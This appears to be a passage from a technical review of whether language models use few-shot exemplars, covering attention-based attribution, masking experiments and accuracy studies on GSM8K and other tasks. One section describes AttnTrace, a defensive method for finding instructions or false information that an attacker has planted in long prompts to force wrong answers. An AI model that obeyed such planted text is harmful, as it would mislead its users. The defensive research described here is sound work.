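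These studies used different models, so it is hard to know whether their results differ because of the tasks. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of tasks in one model, LLaMA-7B. One was to name a country's capital. The other was to answer 1 if a string had at least six characters and 0 otherwise, as in "wkc->0, fezffgghijk->1".

One exemplar raised accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70%. Accuracy on the length task rose above 80% only with more than seven exemplars, because no single exemplar shows where the boundary lies.

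Zheng and colleagues then took the vector at the last "->" of a normal prompt and inserted it at the same place in a prompt without useful exemplars. On the capitals task, a vector from a prompt with three or more exemplars worked as well as the exemplars, but on the length task, accuracy stayed near chance.

For tasks of the second kind, they tried inserting the vectors at all the exemplars' answers instead, in a prompt with random answers. For strings of the letters a and b, this gave 66%, compared with 57% for the single vector and 78% for real exemplars. Averaging the single vector over many prompts raised its score to 61%. But on a rule about whether a digit is at least 5, the averaged vector did slightly better than the vectors at the answers, with 62% compared with 60%.

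The difference between the two tasks explains most of the other results. Translating into French or naming a capital mainly requires task recognition. Once a middle layer has identified the task, a single vector can hold that information, and the layers above can work without attending to the examples. For these tasks, low attention to the examples in the upper layers is least informative about whether they shaped the answer.

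When the exemplars contain something that the model has to look up for each question, such as which of 77 labels fits, the final position does have to attend to them after the model has identified the question's topic. We expect some heads to put visible weight on the exemplars, but mostly on the labels and not necessarily in the last layer, as with the label-reading heads in Qwen3-4B.

Solving grade-school math problems with worked exemplars seems closer to translation. But none of these experiments used worked solutions, which take many steps, and the model could attend to the exemplars again at each step. Masking the exemplars from a given layer onward on GSM8K would help to settle the question. If accuracy stayed normal even with the mask starting at layer 1, the model would not need the exemplars. If accuracy was low with that mask but recovered as the starting point moved up to the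 middle layers, the model would be using the exemplars in its early layers, and we should expect a blank attention map for the last layer.

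## When is attention weight evidence of use?

A statement that a model "attends to its exemplars" can lead readers to believe any of three things:

1. A head put weight on an exemplar token.
2. The token contributed something to the head's output.
3. The answer depended on the token.

An attention map shows only where a head put weight. A token's contribution also depends on its value vector, and only an experiment on the whole model can show whether the answer depended on that token.

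### From weight to contribution

Suppose that a head puts 0.7 of its weight on an attention sink and 0.1 on an exemplar token, and that their value vectors differ in length:

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Exemplar token | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |

The sink has seven times the weight, but the exemplar token contributes about 21 times as much.

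Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this into a general measure. They write what a head adds at position i as a sum over tokens:

$$y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here x is the token's vector when it enters the layer, the bracket is its value vector, and the matrix W^O maps that vector back to the residual stream. The contribution of token j is the length of its term, ‖a_ij f(x_j)‖. This differs slightly from multiplying the attention weight by the length of the value vector, because W^O can stretch some vectors and shrink others.

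BERT is a 2018 model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. On 992 Wikipedia passages, its attention heads put a lot of weight on periods, commas and the marker that separates two paragraphs, but by this measure those tokens contributed little. For the separator, weight and the length of f(x) had a rank correlation of −0.69, so higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors and the two largely cancelled. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75) but hardly more weight (0.06).

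The length of f(x) typically varied by only about 22% around a head's average. If that also holds in current models, attention weight approximates contribution fairly well when we compare ordinary exemplar words with ordinary question words, but poorly for attention sinks and punctuation.

A large contribution can still make no difference to the answer. Another token's contribution may cancel it, as (−3, 0) cancels (3, 0), or later layers may not use the head's output.

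### Following weight through the layers

Measuring contributions in one layer also misses the indirect route through other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to include it, which they call attention rollout. It averages the attention weights of all heads in layer l into one matrix W_l, mixes that with the identity matrix I, and multiplies the results together:

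$$A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R_l=A_l\,R_{l-1},\qquad R_1=A_1$$

The identity matrix represents the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward. Each entry of R is the sum, over all paths from one token to a later position, of the product of the weights along each path.

In the two-layer model that translated "cat" after seeing "dog = chien", the head at "cat" put 0.8 of its weight on "chien" in layer 1, which becomes 0.4 after the mixing. In layer 2, the last "=" put nearly all of its weight on "cat", which becomes 0.5. Rollout therefore gives "chien" a score of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, although the last "=" never attended to "chien".

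Attention rollout assumes that exactly half of every vector comes from the residual stream, that all heads count equally, and that value vectors and feed-forward networks have no effect. Abnar and Zuidema themselves warn about these simplifications, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still treats rollout as an approximation, not a record of how the internal vectors develop.

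Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a small six-layer model that read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had one of 0.71. They also used a larger model trained to judge film reviews, where they compared both scores with gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each token). The correlations there were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

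Neither model had a causal mask. With one, rollout favors early tokens, as Abnar and Zuidema point out. For example, if a text has three tokens and every head spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it can attend to, rollout from the third token gives the first token 32% of the weight after two layers and more than 99.9% after 32. Exemplars usually come first in the prompt, so rollout would tend to overstate their importance. In *AtMan* (2023), an adaptation of rollout to a decoder had a mean average precision of 23.1 on a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with 73.7 for a method that changes the attention and measures the effect on the output.

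### "Attention is not explanation"

The best-known debate about attention weights took place in 2019, mostly over small text classifiers. In these classifiers, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word. An attention layer then averaged these vectors, and a final layer chose the label.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. They found neither to be reliably true:

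- **Agreement.** They ranked the words of each text by weight and compared this with rankings by gradient and by the effect of leaving the word out. On film reviews from IMDB, the average correlations were about 0.37 and 0.30.
- **Shuffling.** They reassigned the weights to random words 100 times per text. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had had most of the weight.
- **Search.** For each text, they looked for weights as different as possible from the real ones that moved the output by no more than a set amount (0.01 for classification). In one negative review, the real weights singled out "waste" and the alternative ones "was", with the same prediction.

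Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but objected to the other two. Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would compute those weights from the text. An explanation can also be correct even if a second one exists. Unsurprisingly, many different weighted averages give the same result when the output is yes or no and reviews average 179 words.

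They also asked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On a task with news articles, forcing the attention weights to be equal lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights there could have had little effect. They then succeeded in training whole models to make the same predictions as the original with very different attention weights, which supports part of Jain and Wallace's case. On IMDB, such a model scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

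But the weights of these rival models were worth less. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave different sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. These are its F1 scores:

| Weights | Diabetes (hospital notes) | Anemia (hospital notes) | SST (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
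| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best or nearly the best on every task, so they pick out informative words, but this doesn't prove that the original model relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model arrived at its output. Only a faithful explanation can show whether a model uses its exemplars.

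The rival models may also have been possible partly because the tasks were easy. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights when the task was question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights show which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. In one type of model, which attended to whole sentences, they compared removing the sentence with the highest weight to removing a random one. In 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither changed the label. They think this is partly because several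 sentences often point to the same label, so any one of them is enough.

They then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the label changed. Ranking the items by gradient instead usually changed the label after fewer removals. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

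### What carries over to a language model

The mixing problem is worse in a decoder-only model. The classifiers mixed words once and then attended once, but a vector in layer 20 of a language model has already been through 19 rounds of attention. The shuffling and search results are also harder to transfer to language models. Those experiments replaced the weights of a model's only attention layer, while Qwen2.5-7B has 784 attention heads. It is also much harder to preserve a model's output when that output is a 100-token worked solution instead of a yes or no.

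Serrano and Smith's finding about redundancy probably matters most for few-shot prompts. Eight exemplars that all demonstrate the same format are redundant by design. Removing the one with the most attention weight may not change the output, even if the model depends on having at least one exemplar.

### Learning which heads to count

If some heads matter more than others, one can let removal experiments decide how much each head's weights should count. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this with a method called AT2. The score of a piece of text s is

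$$\tau(s)=\sum_h \theta_h\,a_h(s)$$

where a_h(s) is the weight that head h puts on the whole of s, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ_h is a learned number for that head. To find these numbers, they took 2,000 prompts and masked a random half of the tokens 32 times in each. They recorded how probable the original answer remained, then fitted the θs so that the scores predicted these probabilities. That takes 64,000 runs of the model, but afterwards a new prompt needs no removals.

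In the earlier example of two heads, swapping the coefficients changes whether the exemplars or the question scores higher. Head A put 80% of its weight on the exemplars and 10% on the question, and head B put 0% and 90%. With coefficients of θ = 0.1 for head A and θ = 1 for head B, the exemplars score 0.08 and the question 0.91. With the coefficients swapped, the exemplars score 0.80 and the question 0.19.

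Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge a method by two removal tests. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log probability after removing the k highest-scoring pieces:

$$\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X\text{ without the top }k)$$

If removing the top five sentences lowers the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.05, the drop in log probability is ln 10, or about 2.3. The other test, the linear datamodeling score, removes random sets of pieces and measures the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities.

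On both tests, AT2 did better than averaging all heads and about as well as methods that need many removals for each new prompt. Averaging did especially badly on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Attention weights can therefore predict the effects of removal if removal experiments have first shown which heads to trust. The tests covered tasks such as summarizing news and answering questions about passages. It is not yet known whether the same heads would be the right ones for few-shot exemplars.

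### Finding planted texts

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to find texts that an attacker has planted in a long prompt to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. It scores each text by its five tokens with the most weight, since the other tokens mostly add noise. It also repeats the measurement 30 times, each time with a random 40% of the texts, because several planted texts in one prompt would otherwise split the weight.

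Each method selected five texts. The table shows the share of these that were planted, using Llama-3.1-8B. The planted texts were instructions in the first three datasets and false information in the last three.

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 77% | 72% | 81% | 87% | 75% | 84% |
| AT2 | 87% | 86% | 95% | 66% | 66% | 60% |
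| Leaving out one text at a time | 17% | 21% | 19% | 24% | 27% | 34% |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 96% | 99% | 96% | 95% | 89% |

AT2 did better than plain averaging on planted instructions but worse on false information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important heads may differ between tasks.

Leaving out one text at a time, the most obvious causal test, did worst. The attacker had planted about five texts with the same aim, so removing any one of them did not change the answer. The same test on eight similar exemplars could make each one look useless.

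AttnTrace also passes a removal test. With three planted instructions per prompt on MuSiQue, deleting the five highest-scoring texts cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%. For answers by GPT-5, the rate fell from 60% to 0%. But GPT-5's weights are not public, so Wang and colleagues used those of Llama-3.1-8B instead, and Llama's attention can't have caused GPT-5's answers. The method evidently finds texts that would lead many models to the answer. This is easier when a planted text states the answer outright, which an exemplar about books and pens does not do for a question about eggs.

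### Passing credit through the answer

In a worked solution, much of an exemplar's influence may pass through sentences that the model has already written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this with a method called CAGE. It starts from any method that scores how much each earlier piece of text influenced each generated piece. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each generated piece has incoming scores that sum to 1. With these scores in a matrix A, the total influence over all paths is

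$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A\,(I-A)^{-1}$$

Suppose that a model writes one sentence of reasoning and then its final answer, with these direct scores:

| | Exemplars | Question | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Final answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The exemplars have 5% of the direct influence on the final answer, but 53% when their influence through the reasoning is included (0.05 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.53).

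Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE by deleting a prompt's sentences in order of their scores and measuring how fast the answer's probability fell. They combined CAGE with five scoring methods on three datasets, and it improved the result in all 80 comparisons in their main tables. The average gain was 11% on two datasets and 16% on the third, a set of mathematics word problems.

The choice of scoring method made a bigger difference than CAGE did. On the word problems with Llama 3 8B, multiplying attention by gradients scored 0.429 without CAGE and 0.409 with it (lower is better). Deleting sentences directly scored 0.285 without CAGE, which was already better than both attention-based results, and 0.221 with it.

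CAGE also can't show that a prompt was unnecessary. Because each row sums to 1, the parts of the prompt always share 100% of the credit for an answer. The exemplars could get 53% of the credit even if the model would have written the same answer without them.

### Last-layer attention against random scores

Removal tests can also mislead if they remove different amounts of text for different methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found this flaw in an existing test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. On film reviews, random scores beat attention by 0.132 to 0.052, but they kept 80 words on average while attention kept 17. The paper's corrected test rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

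The table gives results averaged over five datasets. "Keep" measures how well the high-scoring tokens preserve the output on their own, and "remove" measures how much the output changes without them. Higher is better for both.

| Scores | Llama-3.1-8B, keep | Llama-3.1-8B, remove | Mistral-7B, keep | Mistral-7B, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
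| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Token vector times gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's method) | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

On the "remove" test, last-layer attention did no better than random scores in Llama and only slightly better in Mistral. The Llama average depends heavily on one dataset, BoolQ. Without it, attention would beat random scores by 0.567 to 0.502. Even so, these results only weakly support using attention in the last layer, which Cheng and colleagues mapped, to measure importance. Gradient methods were not reliably better, and most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text was kept or removed.

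### When does attention do well?

Attention weights agree best with other measures of a token's importance when each vector still represents its own token. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith found that attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better, in models that did not mix information between tokens before the attention layer. In Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer model, the correlation between raw attention weights and the effect of blanking out a word fell from 0.69 in the first layer to 0.10 in the second.

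Attention weight is also better evidence of use when a few words decide the prediction. In hospital notes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot when the model had predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suppose that this is because a handful of words are enough to indicate the diagnosis.

Attention weight is also better evidence of use when experiments have shown which heads matter and when the text in question states the answer, as in the successes of AT2 and AttnTrace. Worked exemplars for a mathematics problem meet few of these favorable conditions, because their influence can pass through many layers, no single word is decisive, and they don't contain the answer. Labels in classification prompts meet more of them, since heads that affect the answer attend to the labels they copy.

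High attention weight is decent evidence of use when it comes from a head with a known effect on the task. Low weight from the answer's positions is decent evidence against direct use if it holds across all heads and layers, but it is not evidence for or against indirect use.

### What masking can get wrong

Masking a head's attention to the exemplars tests directly whether the answer depends on that attention, but it also raises the head's other weights, because they must still sum to 1. If the head had 40% of its weight on the exemplars, 40% on the question and 20% on the template, masking the exemplars would leave 67% on the question and 33% on the template. The answer could then change because of the extra weight on the question. The problem is smaller in a head with 70% on a sink and 9% on the exemplars, where the other weights would rise by only a tenth.

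One alternative is to keep all the weights unchanged and zero out only what the exemplars contribute. Huang and Chan call this fixed routing, as opposed to dynamic routing, in which the model recomputes its attention. With fixed routing the question gains no weight, but the head's output shrinks. Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights to avoid outputs smaller than any that occurred in training. Bakalova and colleagues avoided both problems by taking keys and values from another prompt, though the result then depends on which prompt they chose.

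Masked prompts are also unlike anything in the training data. They leave gaps in the position numbers and may remove an attention sink. A useful control is to replace the exemplars with irrelevant text of the same length and mask that. If masking the irrelevant text lowers accuracy as much as masking the exemplars does, the mask itself is causing the drop.

Masking can also make exemplars look less important than they were. If an experimenter disables a few heads, others may supply the same information, as may have happened in Gao and Gao's test on six heads. Masking the exemplars in every head prevents that, but the model may still rely on another part of the prompt. For example, it might write out its steps because of the exemplars in the intact run, and because of the instruction to reason step by step in the masked run. The experiment would show that the model could do without the exemplars,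 but not that it made no use of them in the intact run.

### A four-cell test

To separate the direct route from the indirect one, an experimenter can block each on its own. The test runs the same prompts four times, with the exemplars masked in all layers and heads from different positions:

| | Question and template can attend to exemplars | Question and template cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer can attend to exemplars** | Both routes open | Direct route only |
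| **Answer cannot** | Indirect route only | Both routes closed |

With invented accuracies, the main patterns would be:

| Both open | Direct only | Indirect only | Both closed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | The model does not need the exemplars |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% | It needs the direct route |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% | It needs the indirect route |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% | Either route is enough |
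| 90% | 60% | 60% | 60% | It needs both routes together |
| 90% | 75% | 75% | 60% | Each route supplies part of the benefit |

The toy translation model fits the third row of the table because its last "=" never attends to the exemplar. The answer's rows in an attention map could look equally blank in the table's first and third cases, though the exemplars are essential only in the third.

A single number summarizes how the routes combine:

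$$I=P_{\text{both open}}-P_{\text{direct only}}-P_{\text{indirect only}}+P_{\text{both closed}}$$

It is −30 points when either route is enough, +30 when the model needs both, and zero in the other four patterns. Closing only one route at a time would not distinguish the first pattern from the fourth, and would wrongly suggest that the exemplars don't matter.

For the results to be meaningful, the last token of the prompt must count as part of the answer, because its attention row produces the first generated token. The first token of the prompt should stay visible if it serves as an attention sink. A fifth run, with the exemplars deleted, is also needed. If accuracy with both routes masked is far below accuracy in that run, the masks are reducing accuracy in some way other than by hiding the exemplars.

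The test should also include a task that the model can't do without exemplars, such as one with invented labels, to confirm that the masks work. It also needs enough problems to detect small differences. On the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.8 points, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Either comparing the four runs problem by problem or measuring the probability of a fixed solution would make the test more sensitive.

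Yan and colleagues' blocking test is close to the "indirect only" cell. The drop in accuracy they found rules out the first, third and fourth patterns for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the problems they used, unless losing an attention sink caused the drop. The test doesn't show how much the indirect route contributed.

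## Do recent models still use worked examples?

There seems to be no published four-cell test on GSM8K. Most of the evidence comes from a simpler comparison, in which researchers give a model the same problems with and without exemplars. Cheng and colleagues did this before examining attention maps, and found that recent models solved mathematics problems about as well without exemplars as with them.

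### Accuracy on mathematics problems

The experiments used instruction-tuned models, mostly from 2024, and the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH. The models included Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), LLaMA 3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2 and Ministral-8B. LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, both from 2023, served as comparisons. Every prompt included the instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

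At first, exemplars seemed to help on GSM8K. However, the scoring script took the last number in a response as the model's answer, and for responses written without exemplars, this was often a different number. In one case the boxed answer, 6, was correct, but the script recorded 12. When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the boxed answer, the zero-shot scores rose above the few-shot ones. That comparison was uneven because they had corrected only the zero-shot scores, but they corrected all scores in the later experiments and exemplars still didn't help.

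Those experiments tested seven methods of choosing eight exemplars from the training set, such as picking similar problems or solutions with many steps. Few-shot accuracy was usually no higher than zero-shot accuracy. With other numbers of exemplars, few-shot prompting occasionally beat zero-shot by about 0.2 points on GSM8K, but it did worse in nearly every setting on MATH.

LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and the small LLaMA3.2-1B gained clearly from exemplars, but Qwen2.5-1.5B did not. Size can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA2-7B, from 2023, is much larger than Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 2024. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned step-by-step reasoning in training. None of their attention maps shows a model that gained from exemplars.

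One of their own results is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong models ignore exemplars, because rewriting the exemplars changed accuracy. Exemplars with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally gave higher accuracy than the traditional ones. With six exemplars from Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen2.5-72B even beat its zero-shot score on MATH.

### Learning the format

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, separated format from reasoning by scoring the same solutions in two ways. Solutions in the GSM8K dataset end with four number signs and the answer, as in "#### 9". The strict score accepts an answer only in that form. For the lenient score, the model gets a second prompt asking it to state just the final number. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B with random exemplars from the dataset and no instruction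 about the format:

| Exemplars | Strict score | Answers in an invalid format | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 84.5% |

By the lenient score, the model solved 87% of the problems with one exemplar and slightly fewer with 16. The strict score alone would therefore give the false impression that the model learned arithmetic from the exemplars. Adding a written instruction about the format raised the strict score with one exemplar to 83.3%.

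Picking up a format is still using the exemplars. Nothing else in these prompts mentioned the number signs, yet with 16 exemplars about 95% of the answers were in a valid form. The model may have known the format from training, since GSM8K is an old and popular dataset, but it needed the exemplars to produce it. Qwen2.5-7B, which is also the model in Cheng and colleagues' attention maps, therefore does not ignore exemplars in general. Their prompts already included an instruction to box the answer, so the model had less to learn from the exemplars.

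### Corrupting the exemplars

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the content of the exemplars mattered by corrupting them in three ways: replacing half the tokens with "XXX", shuffling the words, or replacing every word with "XXX". In most settings, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models hardly changed. The 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced.

"All the words" seems to mean all the words of the solution. The printed example keeps the exemplar's question and the instruction, and replaces only the solution with a row of XXXs. The prompt therefore still showed what kind of problem would follow and where the answer should go.

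Corrupting the exemplars could also do little to lower accuracy, since the intact exemplars had done little to raise it. The test does show that these models don't copy blindly, since a model that imitated its exemplars would have answered with XXXs. The same test would be more informative on LLaMA2-7B, where the corruption could remove a real benefit.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), an influential earlier paper, also found that corrupting the exemplars did little damage, and it examined which parts of them mattered. It tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets with 16 exemplars per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by at most about 5 points, and by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

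Other changes did more harm. Replacing the exemplars' inputs with random sentences from elsewhere lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. So these models did use their exemplars, but mostly for task recognition. The exemplars showed which labels were possible and what the inputs looked like, and it mattered little which input was paired with which label.

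Even that finding depends on the model. Pan and colleagues found that the performance gap between correct and random labels widened with larger models and with more examples in the prompt.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

An appendix by Cheng and colleagues compares individual answers as well as totals. LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight, but only half of these were the same problems:

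| | Right with exemplars | Wrong with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without exemplars** | 1,045 | 91 |
| **Wrong without exemplars** | 92 | 91 |

Adding the exemplars corrected 92 wrong answers and made 91 correct answers wrong. The model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Cheng and colleagues write that exemplars can subtly influence the model's internal activations and reasoning, which contradicts their statement that models largely ignore exemplars.

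However, almost any change to a prompt can change some answers, so the test needs a control with irrelevant text of the same length. Ideally, it would use two such texts and measure how many outcomes change when one replaces the other. If that number were also around 180, the 183 changes in the table would be no evidence that the model uses the exemplars' content. If it were 60, most of the 183 changes would need an explanation other than the model's general sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

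The measured difference between the two accuracies was 0.08 points. With 183 changed outcomes, that difference has a standard error of about one point, so the experiment could have missed a true gain or loss of up to about two points.

Pushkin and colleagues come close to providing the missing control. They compared genuine exemplars from the dataset, which had solutions written by people, with genuine exemplars whose solutions the tested model had written. The table shows lenient scores on GSM8K for the prompts with exemplars, averaged over 10 random selections.

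| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| 8 exemplars from the dataset | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| 8 exemplars by the model | 83.3% | 89.4% | 75.8% |
| 8 by the model, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |

Mathstral, a model specialized in mathematics, lost more than 10 points with the dataset's exemplars and almost nothing with its own. Both prompts contain eight solved problems, so extra text alone can't explain the gap. Pushkin and colleagues think that adapting to someone else's style distracts the model from the problem. A difference in difficulty could also contribute, since the self-written exemplars include only problems that the model had solved.

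Llama-3.1-8B gained 12.5 points from the dataset's exemplars, but 14.1 from "Let's think step by step" alone. All of Cheng and colleagues' prompts told the model to reason step by step, so their experiments show that exemplars add little to such an instruction, but did not test what exemplars do without it.

### Reasoning models

Some developers advise against using any exemplars with models that write long reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends describing the problem and the output format directly, though its results table includes a score with three exemplars on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. According to *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's guide to its own reasoning models also recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts.

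Wang and colleagues suspected that the usual exemplars were too crude for such models, so they instead used long solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written for problems similar to the test question. They tested three Qwen3 models and two smaller models trained on R1's output. All five became less accurate, and adding more exemplars lowered accuracy further. On AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, three exemplars lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%.

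Some of the mistakes came from the exemplars. One test question was about choosing chairs from a row of 16 so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides. The exemplar had a rule forbidding certain neighbors, and the model solved the test question as if no two chosen chairs could be adjacent.

Another example from Wang and colleagues is less convincing. In a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the model reused the idea of splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each sum to 18. The paper treats this as a misapplied step, but it is correct if the number uses each of those digits once. A number is divisible by 11 only if the sum of its digits in odd positions and the sum in even positions differ by a multiple of 11. Here the two sums add up to 36, so their difference must be even. It can't be 22, because the smaller sum would then be 7, and four different digits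 from 1 to 8 sum to at least 10. Both sums must therefore be 18.

These models therefore attended to their exemplars closely enough to be misled by them, but exemplars could also help. In another procedure, the model first compared the exemplar with the test question and noted which ideas might transfer, then solved the question with those notes in place of the exemplar. Combined with a round of self-correction, this procedure raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score 12 points above its score without exemplars, though some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

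Outside mathematics, DeepSeek's advice can be wrong even for DeepSeek-R1. Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, had it sort Amazon reviews into five classes from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive":

| Exemplars | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.8% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 91.3% | 86.6% | 82.6% |

The peak at 30 exemplars may be partly luck, since there was only one set of exemplars for each number. But every few-shot score is above the zero-shot score, and all seven models did better with 50 exemplars than with none. A model can recognize a happy customer without exemplars, but it needs them to draw the line between "Positive" and "Strongly Positive" where these annotators did.

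Examples can also improve reasoning models' performance on mathematics, as they did for Qwen3-14B in the many-shot experiments by Chung and colleagues. So "consistently" is too strong for reasoning models in general.

The effect of examples also depends on how well a model does without them. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning from generalizations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples raised the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat 7B by 29 points and that of Claude 3 Haiku by 25. They had little effect on most of the best models and lowered the accuracy of Claude 3 Opus by 7 points. In mathematics, too, the models that could already do the task had little to gain.

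### Information found only in the exemplars

Exemplars can also specify the task. In an example from *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, and the model must complete the pair for the USA. The answer could be Washington if the task is to name the capital, or New York if it is to name the largest city. Replacing the exemplars with Australia and Sydney, and Turkey and Istanbul, rules out capitals. The model has already learned both mappings, but without the exemplars it could not determine which one the user wants.

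When the labels are arbitrary, the model has to learn from the examples which label goes with which input, which is called task learning. Pan and colleagues report that, with 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well when the labels were arbitrary numbers as when they were the normal words.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They place 16 fruits on a hidden 4 × 4 grid and call each arrangement a world. The prompt lists the fruits in the order visited by a random walk between neighboring cells, such as "avocado, mango, strawberry". It then gives six pairs in which the second fruit lies two places to the right of the first, followed by the first fruit of a seventh pair, and the model must name the second. Each exemplar is a complete problem of this kind with its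 answer, from a world where the same fruits are arranged differently. Together, the exemplars show how to use the walk, but none contains the answer to the test question.

Nine models, some from 2026, did better with exemplars than without. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 exemplars, although it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The Qwen3 models benefited even when the grids in the exemplars had a different shape from the one in the test question.

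This study also includes a kind of control that the GSM8K experiments lacked. The researchers kept the exemplars' walks but replaced the second fruit of each pair with a random one, which hardly changes the length or format. The Qwen3 models' accuracy dropped substantially, so the gain depended on the exemplars being correct.

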